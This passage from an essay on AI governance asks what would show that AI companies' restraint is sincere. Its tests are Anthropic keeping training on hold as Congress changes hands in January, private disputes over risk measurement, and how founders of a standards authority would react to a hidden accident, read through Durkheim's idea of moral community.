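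January will provide an imperfect test. If a rival overtook Anthropic before then and Anthropic still kept its training on hold, its restraint would be hard to explain by fear of the race. But the Democrats take control of Congress that month, and Lotz notes growing calls for restrictions on AI, so a company that wanted to impress legislators would also have reason to wait. Restraint would be more convincing if it continued after Congress had passed a law or lost interest.

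The argument about measurement could be more revealing, because it is mostly private. A company that cared only about its position would hold out for the measure that let it continue, but one that felt bound by the common rule might accept a measure that required it to slow down before its rival.

The standards authority may eventually supply the best evidence. Suppose its auditors found that one of the three founders had hidden a serious accident. If the other two said nothing, or complained only when it helped them win customers, the authority would be an arrangement of convenience. If they published the finding and penalised the offender, even though they risked losing a founding member and having their own records treated the same way, they would be behaving as Durkheim thought members of a moral community do.
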